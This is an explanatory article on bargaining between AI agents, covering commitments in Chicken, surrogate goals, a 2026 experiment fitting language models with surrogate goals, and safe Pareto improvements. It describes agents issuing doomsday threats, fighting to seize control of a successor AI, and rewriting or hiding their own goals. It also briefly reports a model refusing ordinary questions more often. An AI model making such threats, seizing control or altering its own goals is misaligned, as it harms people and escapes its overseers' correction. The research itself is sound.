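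In the Chicken game above, each side expects 2.67 from the mixed equilibrium, and the two sides have 6 to divide. A careful commitment could therefore give A anything between 2.67 and 3.33. Both sides apply the same bargaining rule to settle on one number. Each then does better by honouring the split than by playing the original game, and neither carries out its threat.

Clifton admits that these commitments are brittle. They fail if the sides use different bargaining rules, or the same rule with slightly different estimates of the payoffs. If A calculates its own share as 3.1 and B calculates its own as 3, they demand a total of 6.1, and both carry out their threats over a difference of 0.1. Clifton suggests that they could instead commit to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, which would give them a chance to discover and resolve small differences.

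A side that expects to win the race to commit also has little reason to be careful. It expects 5, and any split that gives it 5 would leave B at most the 2.67 that B can expect from the mixed equilibrium. Careful commitments therefore appeal most to sides that are unsure who would commit first. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open the related question of why a player would take part in a program game.

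Another approach is to make the standards of fairness more flexible. Stastny and co-authors (2021) studied such disagreements between learning agents and proposed what they call a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. In the example with the two fairness rules, suppose A prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky division but will accept Nash's. If B insists on Nash's rule, A takes 1/2 and avoids a conflict.

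Flexibility has the same weakness as the promise to back down. A stubborn B always gets its favourite rule from a flexible A, so B has no reason to become flexible. If both are flexible, they still need a way to choose between the rules. A coin toss would give A 7/12 and B 5/12 on average, but it would work only if both regarded it as fair.

Clifton also points to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. An agent accepts an unfair offer some of the time, but not often enough for the other side to gain by making it. Suppose B considers an even split fair, and A offers B only 1/3. If B accepts with a probability just under 3/4, demanding 2/3 gives A slightly less on average than the 1/2 it would get from an even split. A therefore gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks is fair.

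If A sincerely believes that 2/3 is fair and insists on it, this response reduces the chance of conflict from certainty to about 1/4. By resisting exploitation, B gets only about 1/4 on average, when it could have had 1/3 by always accepting. A 1/4 chance of conflict is also very high if the conflict would be catastrophic. B could reduce that chance by accepting more often, but A would then gain from asking for too much.

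Commitments could also have several layers. Clifton suggests that if two sides' first demands clash, they could move to a second round of bargaining, and to a third if that fails. But the less each side loses from a clash, the more it may be tempted to begin with a high demand. How well the layers work therefore depends on what the fallback gives each side. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem with programs that renegotiate when their original demands would lead to conflict.

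## Surrogate goals that deflect threats

Some conflicts will probably happen despite mediators, fairness rules and conditional commitments. Surrogate goals could make these conflicts less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owner really values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a threat against a business owner, Bob, who has let an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

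Now suppose Bob has told the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she still loses $100 but Bob loses nothing. The advertising is the default threat and the burning is the surrogate threat.

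Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann (2017) first published the idea and named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, a woman who might face death threats makes herself dread the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make one instead. Baumann thought the technique was more realistic for advanced AI systems, because people can't easily change what they care about. He tentatively suggested that people's strong reactions to flag burning might be a human version of it.

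### What each side gains

Suppose Bob loses 5 and Alice gains 5 if the agent gives in. If Alice runs the advertisements, she loses 1 and Bob loses 10. The agent gives in to 70% of threats, whether default or surrogate.

| Alice's threat | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| To run hostile advertising | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2 |
| To burn the same amount of money | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2 |

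The surrogate goal saves Bob 3 on average and leaves Alice's gain unchanged.

Refusing can make sense for the agent, even though giving in costs Bob 5 and the advertising would cost him 10, because Alice would lose by threatening if she expected the agent to give in less than one time in six. As in Chicken, the two sides may also expect different equilibria. The Effective Altruism Foundation edition of Clifton's agenda describes one in which Alice threatens and the agent gives in, and another in which the agent would refuse and Alice makes no threat. If each side expects the equilibrium it prefers, Alice threatens, the agent refuses, and the advertisements run.

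A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, because Bob still loses 3.5. He would lose nothing if the agent could convince Alice that it would never give in. But Alice would then lose her expected gain of 3.2, so she would have a reason to resist, perhaps by committing herself to the threat first. Bob could also pay Alice 3.2 to leave him alone, which is slightly cheaper for him than the surrogate goal because nobody burns any money. But he would need to know that 3.2 was the right amount and that Alice would otherwise have threatened him. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal works without such estimates.

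Baumann also considers surrogate goals that would make carrying out a threat beneficial. For instance, Bob's agent could treat a $100 donation by Alice to a hospital as if it were hostile advertising. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle because the agent would have to oppose donations used as threats without opposing any others.

### Making the goal believable

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that the agent cares whether money is burned. She has reason to be suspicious, because if Bob faked the surrogate goal and she believed him, the agent could ignore her threat and Bob would lose nothing. But if the goal is real and she doesn't believe that it is, she will threaten to advertise instead, and Bob will expect to lose 6.5, as much as he would without it.

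People usually judge what others value by their actions. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that this makes it hard for a surrogate goal to be both believable and harmless. An agent that often avoids danger shows that it wants to survive. But Bob doesn't want his agent to spend its time stopping strangers from burning banknotes, and if it never does, Alice has little evidence that it cares about the burning.

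Bob could make the surrogate goal more convincing by letting the agent waste some resources on it. Letting Alice inspect or simulate the agent would be a better solution. The Effective Altruism Foundation's edition suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which could show her that the agent has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. Like program games, these solutions require more transparency than large AI models currently have.

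A surrogate goal is also easier to announce before the agent adopts it. Once the agent cares about burned money, it has a reason to keep this secret, because anyone who finds out can use it to threaten the agent. Bob could avoid this problem by publicly building the goal into the agent from the start.

### Making the surrogate the better target

If both threats cost Alice the same and are equally likely to work, she has no reason to prefer the surrogate. The simplest solution is to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for her. If the agent minds Alice burning $90 as much as it minds $100 of advertising, her expected gain from the surrogate threat rises from 3.2 to 3.23.

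Alternatively, the agent could give in to default threats slightly less often. If it gave in to 65% of them, Alice would expect just 2.9 from threatening to advertise. But if she didn't understand the surrogate goal and made the default threat anyway, Bob's expected loss would rise from 6.5 to 6.75.

A small advantage may not be enough if Alice has private information. Suppose she would lose either 0.5 or 1.5 by running the advertisements, depending on how much they would damage her own reputation, and only she knows which. If she would lose 1 by burning the money and 0.5 by advertising, she expects 3.35 from threatening to advertise and 3.2 from threatening to burn money. To be sure of deflecting her threat, Bob must choose a surrogate that would make her lose less than 0.5.

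*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this kind of uncertainty. Making the surrogate more attractive to threateners makes it more likely to deflect threats but weakens Bob's bargaining position. If the surrogate threat is easy to make, it may also attract people who would never have made the default threat. For example, someone who wouldn't risk prison by threatening murder might be willing to threaten to make a platinum sphere. Bob can tolerate some of this, since he loses an average of 3.5 from each surrogate threat instead of 6.5 from each default threat. If all the threats he faces are surrogate threats, he is worse off only if the total number of threats rises by more than 86%.

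Baumann calls the ideal surrogate "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it by targeting the original goal. But a surrogate may not stay neutral. Better mining, for instance, could make platinum spheres cheap. The surrogate's cost to the threatener should therefore rise and fall with the cost of the default threat. Burning money does this fairly well, because Bob can burn whatever the advertising would cost. The legal risks and the damage to Alice's reputation are harder to reproduce.

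Alice might also make both threats at once to put more pressure on the agent. To avoid this, Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate with no upper limit. If the agent minds a $500 fire more than a $100 fire, Alice can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more money, without adding the advertisements.

Deflection is harder still when several people care about the same thing. A death threat, for example, can put pressure on a victim's whole family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, an extortionist would have to make several surrogate threats to have the same effect, and might prefer the single death threat. But if unrelated people share a surrogate goal, a threat aimed at one puts pressure on all of them. Baumann would like people with similar goals to have similar surrogate goals, but he doesn't know how they would agree on which to use.

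Surrogate goals also work only against actions that Alice would take purely as threats. If the advertisements brought in enough customers to cover their cost, she would run them whatever the agent did.

### Surrogates for surrogates

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and argued that it fails because the modified agent would not want to keep its new goal. Bob's agent now considers burned money as bad as hostile advertising. From its own point of view, it expects to lose 6.5 whenever Alice threatens to burn money, and it could reduce this loss to 3.5 by adopting a second surrogate goal. It could then protect the second goal with a third, and so on. It might also delete the surrogate goal so that nobody could threaten it.

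A series of surrogates could leave Bob worse off, because each must be a slightly better target than the one before. Suppose the agent gives in more often with each new surrogate, so that each threat is worth 0.05 more to Alice than the last. After 36 rounds it would give in every time, and Bob would lose 5 per threat instead of 3.5. The surrogates after the first would not have helped him, since burned money was already harmless to him.

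Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake. He concedes that it is unclear how to do this. A complete ban on changing its goals could also prevent changes that would later prove useful.

He thinks the problem wouldn't arise for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy in advance and keeping to it. Such an agent would take surrogate threats seriously because that policy, chosen to serve its original goal, required it. It would never value unburned money for its own sake, so it would have no reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. But Alice would still need evidence that the agent followed this theory.

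### Why the surrogate goal has to come first

If Bob sets the agent's bargaining policy after he knows that a refusal will lead only to burned money, he will be tempted to make it refuse all surrogate threats. But Alice would then lose 1 by threatening to burn money and carrying out the threat, so she would go back to threatening to advertise.

Bob can avoid this temptation by giving the agent the surrogate goal first and then letting it decide how to respond to threats. The agent will weigh the loss of 5 from giving in against a fire it considers as bad as a loss of 10, just as it would have done with the advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The same reasoning applies to the demands an agent makes of others, since an owner who expects conflict to be harmless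 may want the agent to demand more.

Baumann gives another reason to adopt the surrogate goal early. If Bob's agent later commits itself never to give in, Alice may want to punish it to discourage others from doing the same. She can aim this punishment at the surrogate goal as well, if it is already in place.

Developers might accidentally make it impossible for an AI system to adopt a surrogate goal later. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a seemingly sensible rule that a system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone, and believes this would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic, because the system itself would have to judge whether the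 exception applied. It would probably be safer for developers to add the surrogate goal while they can still check it.

### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tested whether language models could learn to respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner called David buy a listing in its online directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. The surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as the rumours would have cost it. The model decides whether David should give in. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore,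 such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. If a model gave in to the threat of rumours 14 times out of 20, it should also give in to the threat of burning money about 70% of the time.

They compared four ways of achieving this:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, with examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and texts that contain no threat.
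- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they trained it to answer each surrogate threat with the responses it had already given to the matching default threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** Ordinary computer code calls the model up to three times. The first call checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second call rewrites the text as the matching default threat. The last call responds to the rewritten text.
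- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation.** This works in the same way, but a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 71 pairs of threats does the rewriting.

In both scaffolding methods, the input to the last call includes neither the surrogate threat nor any mention of surrogate goals. Leaving these out matters because a model might be less likely to give in if its input showed that the threat was harmless. It may also avoid the problem of surrogates for surrogates, because the model never acquires a goal of preventing money from being burned.

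### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, the researchers compared the probability that a model using one of the methods gave in to the surrogate threat with the probability that the unmodified model gave in to the default threat. They squared the difference and averaged the squares over all scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

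The researchers also subtracted the difference they would expect from chance alone. If a model had a 50% probability of giving in to each threat, two sets of 20 responses would still typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with three-step scaffolding a close second. Prompting did much worse than both, and also worse than scaffolding with fine-tuned translation. Fine-tuning and scaffolding left the models' responses to default threats almost unchanged, but prompting did not. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4.

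Even a small mismatch can matter if Alice knows about it. In the worked example, suppose the agent gives in to 67% of surrogate threats and 70% of default threats. Alice expects 3.02 from the surrogate threat to burn money and 3.2 from the default threat to advertise, so she threatens to advertise. To change her mind by lowering her cost of carrying out the surrogate threat, Bob would have to reduce it from 1 to about 0.45. Alice would probably struggle to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, but a more capable AI system that could simulate the agent many times might detect it easily.

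### Side effects

An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally when nobody is making a threat. To test this, the researchers created 1,216 other scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning. Some were deliberately confusing, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. The researchers measured how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money.

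| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a change of more than 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Scaffolding changes unrelated behaviour least because the model receives the original text unchanged unless the first step detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuning produced the closest match to default threats but changed unrelated behaviour more, so the researchers favour scaffolding overall.

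Neither scaffolding nor fine-tuning made the models noticeably worse at standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Scaffolding and fine-tuning generally handled pointless threats well, while the results of prompting varied between models.

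### Limits of the experiment

The paper appeared in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models might follow the simple prompt more accurately. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers could test it with three-step scaffolding on only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers adjusted the prompts that produced the models' default behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made their responses trivial to match. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The final prompts told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The results therefore show whether a method can copy a given pattern of responses, but not how the models would normally respond to threats.

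The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent would have more options. Bob's agent might respond to hostile advertising with a positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. A threat may also affect third parties in ways that the surrogate threat does not. Oesterheld and colleagues expect such cases to make surrogate goals harder to define and test.

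Most importantly, the experiment had no live opponent. The threats were fixed text, so nobody had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make, and nobody tried to word a threat so that the translation step would exaggerate it. The researchers suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. Such opponents might find a separate scaffold easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, but they would still need proof that the scaffold was in use.

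## Safe Pareto improvements to the way agents bargain

Bob's surrogate goal reduces his losses without reducing Alice's gains, whether his agent gives in to most threats or to hardly any. It is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it, so nobody has to predict how that bargaining would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022.

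DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions two possible historical precedents for SPIs: single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Native American warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. DiGiovanni cautions that both differ from SPIs in important ways.

### Why a simple deal may fail

In the symmetric game of Chicken used earlier, the two sides could agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each of them 3 on average and rule out a collision. But a side that expects the other to swerve will refuse, because it expects to get 5 by daring. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that a side may claim to expect the other to swerve even if it doesn't, because the claim strengthens its bargaining position.

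To agree on a single outcome, the two sides may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem by replacing the game with one that both sides will play in the same way, but in which each outcome is at least as good for both as the corresponding outcome of the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument that this replacement is safe depends on two assumptions.

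The first is that players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives them less than some other action whatever the other players do. Deleting such an action therefore doesn't change how they play. It may make other actions dominated, so deletion continues until none remain.

The second assumption is that players treat games of identical structure alike. Two games have identical structure if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs can turn one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant, which doesn't change which of two gambles the player prefers, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmer.

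These assumptions also help people who have to choose a game for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a friend of Alice and Bob who must decide which of two games the pair will play. If one game is an SPI on the other, the friend can choose it without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either.

### A milder game of Chicken

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give B a third action, Concede:

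| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | Each gets −9 | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 8, B gets 0 |
| **A swerves** | A gets 1, B gets 5 | Each gets 3 | A gets 8, B gets 0 |

B always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so the first assumption implies that B never concedes and that the two sides play ordinary Chicken. But if B did concede, the payoffs would total 8, more than in any other outcome.

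The two sides can use this larger total by playing a token game, a game of announcements whose outcome they have agreed in advance to translate into real actions. Each side secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and then both reveal what they wrote. The words have no effect by themselves, but a binding agreement determines what happens next:

| What the papers say | What A and B do | Result |
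|---|---|---|
| A dares, B swerves | B concedes and A pays B 3 | A gets 5, B gets 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | B concedes and A pays B 5 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |
| Both swerve | B concedes and A pays B 4 | Each gets 4 |
| Both dare | They draw lots, and both really dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | Each gets −2 on average |

The token game changes each payoff v in ordinary Chicken to 0.5v + 2.5, so 5 stays the same, 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 3, and each side's payoff from a collision rises from −9 to −2. No outcome is worse for anyone. The token game has the same structure as Chicken, so under the second assumption each side writes down whatever it would otherwise have done. In the mixed equilibrium, each side still dares with probability 1/6, but its average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

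A side that is certain of getting 5 by daring neither gains nor loses from the token game. If it has any doubt that the other side will swerve, it has a reason to sign.

The agreement has to keep some risk of a real collision, because if "dare" and "dare" led to a harmless result, both sides would write "dare" and the game would no longer have the structure of Chicken. The penalty has to stay in proportion to the other payoffs. Since the two sides never have more than 8 to share, −2 is the mildest penalty possible if the agreement treats them alike.

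This creates an enforcement problem. Once "dare" is written on both papers, both sides would rather abandon the agreement than draw lots to decide whether they collide. If they expect to abandon it, daring carries little risk, and the argument that they will play as before fails. The agreement must therefore bind them even when both want to leave it, much as a mediator must be willing to quit when both sides would prefer more talks.

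The second assumption may also fail for people. A government might be bolder when it would lose 2 in a clash instead of 9, even if the gains from daring have shrunk in proportion.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, the players delegate the game to representatives. By default, the players tell the representatives their true goals, but they can jointly agree to assign different ones. As with surrogate goals, each player then needs to know what actually motivates the other's representative.

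*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that token games don't require this kind of transparency. The players can make the choices themselves, and anyone can check afterwards whether they did what the result required. A court could enforce the agreement, or a player that broke it could lose its reputation.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has made navigable. Each country can claim either the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by sending its navy or by making an announcement. A claim to the whole is strictly dominated, so by default both countries claim only the disputed part. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

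The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, without any payments. If A writes "navy" and B writes "announcement", both countries claim the whole seaway, but a lottery decides which of them uses its navy, with A chosen two times in three. Whoever uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so on average A gets 5 and B gets 2. By the same formula, each country would lose 4 instead of 10 in a naval clash. The paper's table gives a loss of 5.5, which appears to be a mistake.

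The countries' compliance would be easy to verify but much harder to enforce. A country that lost the lottery would have to let its rival's navy take control of a seaway that runs partly through its own territory. No court could force a powerful state to accept this. Companies that can sign enforceable contracts seem better placed than rival governments to use token games.

### Burning money and selling the risk

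Each result of a token game has to give both sides the right payoffs, or the game's structure changes. Sometimes the only available outcome gives one side too much. Suppose a result should give A 5 and B 2, but the only way to give A 5 also gives B 5. If B can commit to destroy 3 of its own payoff, the two sides can still use the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this money burning. It has limited value because, if two players have no SPI without it, it can provide an SPI that benefits only one of them.

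Payments between the players are more powerful, because they can create an SPI even when no action is dominated. Suppose A gets 6 instead of 5 by daring alone in Chicken. The token game can then turn each of A's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 and leave B's unchanged. A would lose 6 instead of 9 in a collision, but B would gain nothing. B might ask for a fee, but paying it would leave A worse off than before whenever A dared and B swerved, so the improvement would no longer be safe for A.

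In symmetric Chicken without Concede, payments don't help. Every outcome except the collision gives the two sides a total of 6, so any extra payoff for one side would have to come from the other.

The two sides could still gain by selling a bet to an outsider. They agree that if both papers say "dare", both will actually swerve and each will pay the outsider 12, which leaves each with −9, as in a real collision. After any other result, they play the game as the papers say and the outsider gets nothing. An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks there is a 1/36 chance of receiving 24, so the bet is worth 0.67. If the two sides sell it for that price and split the money, each expects 3 instead of 2.67.

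This resembles insurance in reverse, since the players receive money in advance and pay out when things go badly. Such an SPI exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary, provided an outsider will pay something for the bet. If no outsider will, two separate pairs of players can swap bets.

The scheme replaces destruction with payment, which is a great advantage if the players can pay. But the payment has to hurt them as much as the conflict would, and states may not have enough money to match the damage of a major war. The outsider would also profit if both sides dared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider can't influence the players, but a wealthy outsider might find ways to provoke them.

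### A test on random games

To find out how often these methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For each game, they looked for the SPI that would most increase the players' total payoff, assuming that every outcome left after deleting dominated actions was equally likely.

The simplest SPI is a deal on a single outcome that is at least as good for both players as anything that could happen without it. The table compares this with token games and with Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme of giving representatives new goals:

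| Type of SPI | Share of games with such an SPI | Average gain in total payoff over all games |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Deal on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |
| Representatives with new goals | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Representatives with new goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |

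For comparison, two random payoffs add up to 1 on average. Token games without payments barely improve on a simple deal. Adding payments makes an SPI about five times as common and more than triples the average gain.

In most of these cases, however, only one player can gain. Token games with payments offer one-sided SPIs in 33% of all games, which is 71% of the games in which they offer any SPI. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing but would have no incentive to.

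When both players can gain, they may want different SPIs. Without payments, their favourite token games differ in 39% of these cases. With payments, they differ in 63%, because the players can shift gains between them and each prefers a version that gives it nearly all of the gains. A player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average 9% of the most it could have gained with payments, and 15% without them. The players disagree much less when their representatives have new goals. Without payments, their favourites then differ in 3% of the cases where both can gain, although such SPIs are the rarest in the table.

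The results also depend on which actions players rule out. If they also rule out actions that some random mixture of other actions would beat, token games with payments offer an SPI in 52% of games instead of 46%.

Random games allow a fair comparison of methods, since every method faces the same games, but they don't show how often real disputes have an SPI. In a real dispute over a prize, the payoffs are not independent, because what one side gains the other usually loses, and conflict is far worse than any other outcome. Symmetric Chicken has this pattern, and payments alone can't improve it. The experiment also assumes players can transfer any amount without loss, which is least realistic after a disaster.

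### Programs that renegotiate

Two AI systems that can read each other's code could build an SPI into their programs. In the renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, each side starts with the program it would otherwise have used. If both programs allow renegotiation, they compute the outcome the original programs would have produced. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes one that is better for both sides. If the proposals match, they carry out the proposed outcome. Otherwise, they carry out the original one.

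DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. A demands a 50% share of those values whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands total 130%, so B sets off the device.

The renegotiating versions make the same demands of 50% and 80%. But when the demands clash, both programs propose that each side try to seize control without any doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the resulting fight is less destructive. The two sides could instead agree to let a simulated war decide the outcome. In either case, neither side lowers its demand, so neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

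But if A had proposed a simulated war and B a fight without doomsday devices, the proposals wouldn't have matched and B would have set off the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The disagreement over how to divide the prize can become a disagreement over which improvement to adopt.

### A minimum that each side can expect

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists all the fallbacks it would accept, rather than making a single proposal, and a shared rule picks an outcome that is on both lists. The players have to agree on this rule in advance, but they have no reason to bargain over it, because each can adjust its list to suit any rule.

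The safest fallbacks for a player to list are those that give the other side no more than it would get by giving in completely. In the earlier example of two assistants arranging a meeting, the first assistant can safely accept the third slot as a fallback, because the second employer would get 1 there, the same as from accepting the first slot. The offer therefore doesn't reward the second assistant for holding out.

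If both players reason this way, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. That payoff is 1 for each employer, compared with 0 if the assistants insist on different slots. It is also 1 for each side in symmetric Chicken, compared with −9 in a collision.

The guarantee matters only when conflict is worse than complete surrender. In the first worked case of a dispute over a prize, both sides would rather fight than surrender, so guaranteeing them at least the surrender payoff would help neither. The guarantee is much more valuable when conflict would be catastrophic. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee the players anything above the surrender payoff.

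### What the players have to believe

The result requires each player to be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, it must treat A's program exactly as it would have treated A's original program. If B's program does renegotiate, it may respond to A's extra fallbacks only by accepting some of them.

The argument for this belief is that A can offer the fallback on condition that B doesn't bargain harder in response. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so the offer would give B no reason to do so.

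DiGiovanni discusses two objections. First, B may not look at A's program in such detail. It might only check whether A uses SPIs at all, and demand more from anyone who does. Second, one of the published algorithms offers the fallback without the necessary condition, so an aggressive counterpart has little to lose. DiGiovanni thinks adding the condition would probably fix this, but he hasn't yet confirmed it.

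The proof also assumes that players commit independently of each other. In a race to commit first, each side may hope to influence the other by announcing its program early. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, though he says the work needs more careful checking.

### Why compare only with the default?

Oesterheld identifies what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Proving that an SPI is better for everyone than the players' default doesn't prove that it is better than all their other options. For example, Bob's surrogate goal is better for him than leaving his agent unchanged, but he might do better still by programming the agent never to give in, which the proof doesn't rule out.

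One reply is that Bob should adopt the surrogate goal first, as before, and then let the modified agent decide whether to commit to never giving in. This works if he can keep the two decisions separate.

A more general reply is that renegotiation programs can improve on any original program, including one that never gives in, so the players don't have to single out one default. If Bob finds a better strategy, he can add renegotiation to that too. This reply seems stronger, but it depends on the beliefs about punishment described above.

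### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes conflict less harmful, so agents who expect to use one may demand more. This is similar to moral hazard, where people take greater risks because they are insured.

Suppose A can demand either 50% of a resource, which B always accepts, or 60%, which B accepts 75% of the time. If B refuses, the conflict leaves each side with 10%. Demanding 60% then gives A 47.5% on average, so A demands 50%. Now suppose an SPI makes the conflict milder, leaving each side with 30%. Demanding 60% then gives A 52.5% on average, so A demands 60%. B's average share falls from 50% to 37.5%, and conflict now breaks out 25% of the time. The SPI would have hurt neither side if it had not led A to raise its demand.

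If B expects this, it will refuse to take part in the SPI. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure B. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, A makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that B would not take part.

The difference matters if A commits to 60% because it hopes to use the SPI, and then keeps to that demand even if B refuses. A satisfies participation independence, so B no longer loses by joining. But A would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B would refuse, so it violates foreknowledge independence. If B refuses, the higher demand leads to the full conflict one time in four. Participation independence is enough for DiGiovanni and colleagues' results, but some researchers think foreknowledge independence also matters, which DiGiovanni considers an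 open question.

Token games avoid the simplest form of the problem because all the stakes shrink together. In the Chicken example, the penalty for a collision falls, but the difference between winning and losing also falls, from 4 to 2. A surrogate goal can also limit demands if the agent adopts it before setting them.

Neither method controls what the owners do beforehand. Oesterheld worries that someone who expects to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many earlier decisions differently, including how to train the system. Similarly, a government that expected future conflicts to do little damage might take a harder line for years before any token game began.

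### How early choices could rule SPIs out

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's SPI agenda, published in April 2026, DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without special encouragement. But he doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early AI systems or their developers might make SPIs impossible by mistake, and because AI systems skilled at other tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

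A hasty commitment could leave no room for renegotiation. If B had irrevocably committed to setting off the doomsday device whenever A refused to give it 80%, it could not switch to a milder fight later, even if both sides wanted to. Early choices could also remove the other side's reason to take part, for example by leading it to expect inflated demands.

The Center plans to test current models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out SPIs. Some tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or overlook an SPI when one would clearly help. Others would check whether models can recognise an SPI from a definition, and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The researchers would begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. A follow-up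 guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior & reasoning*, describes the first steps and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

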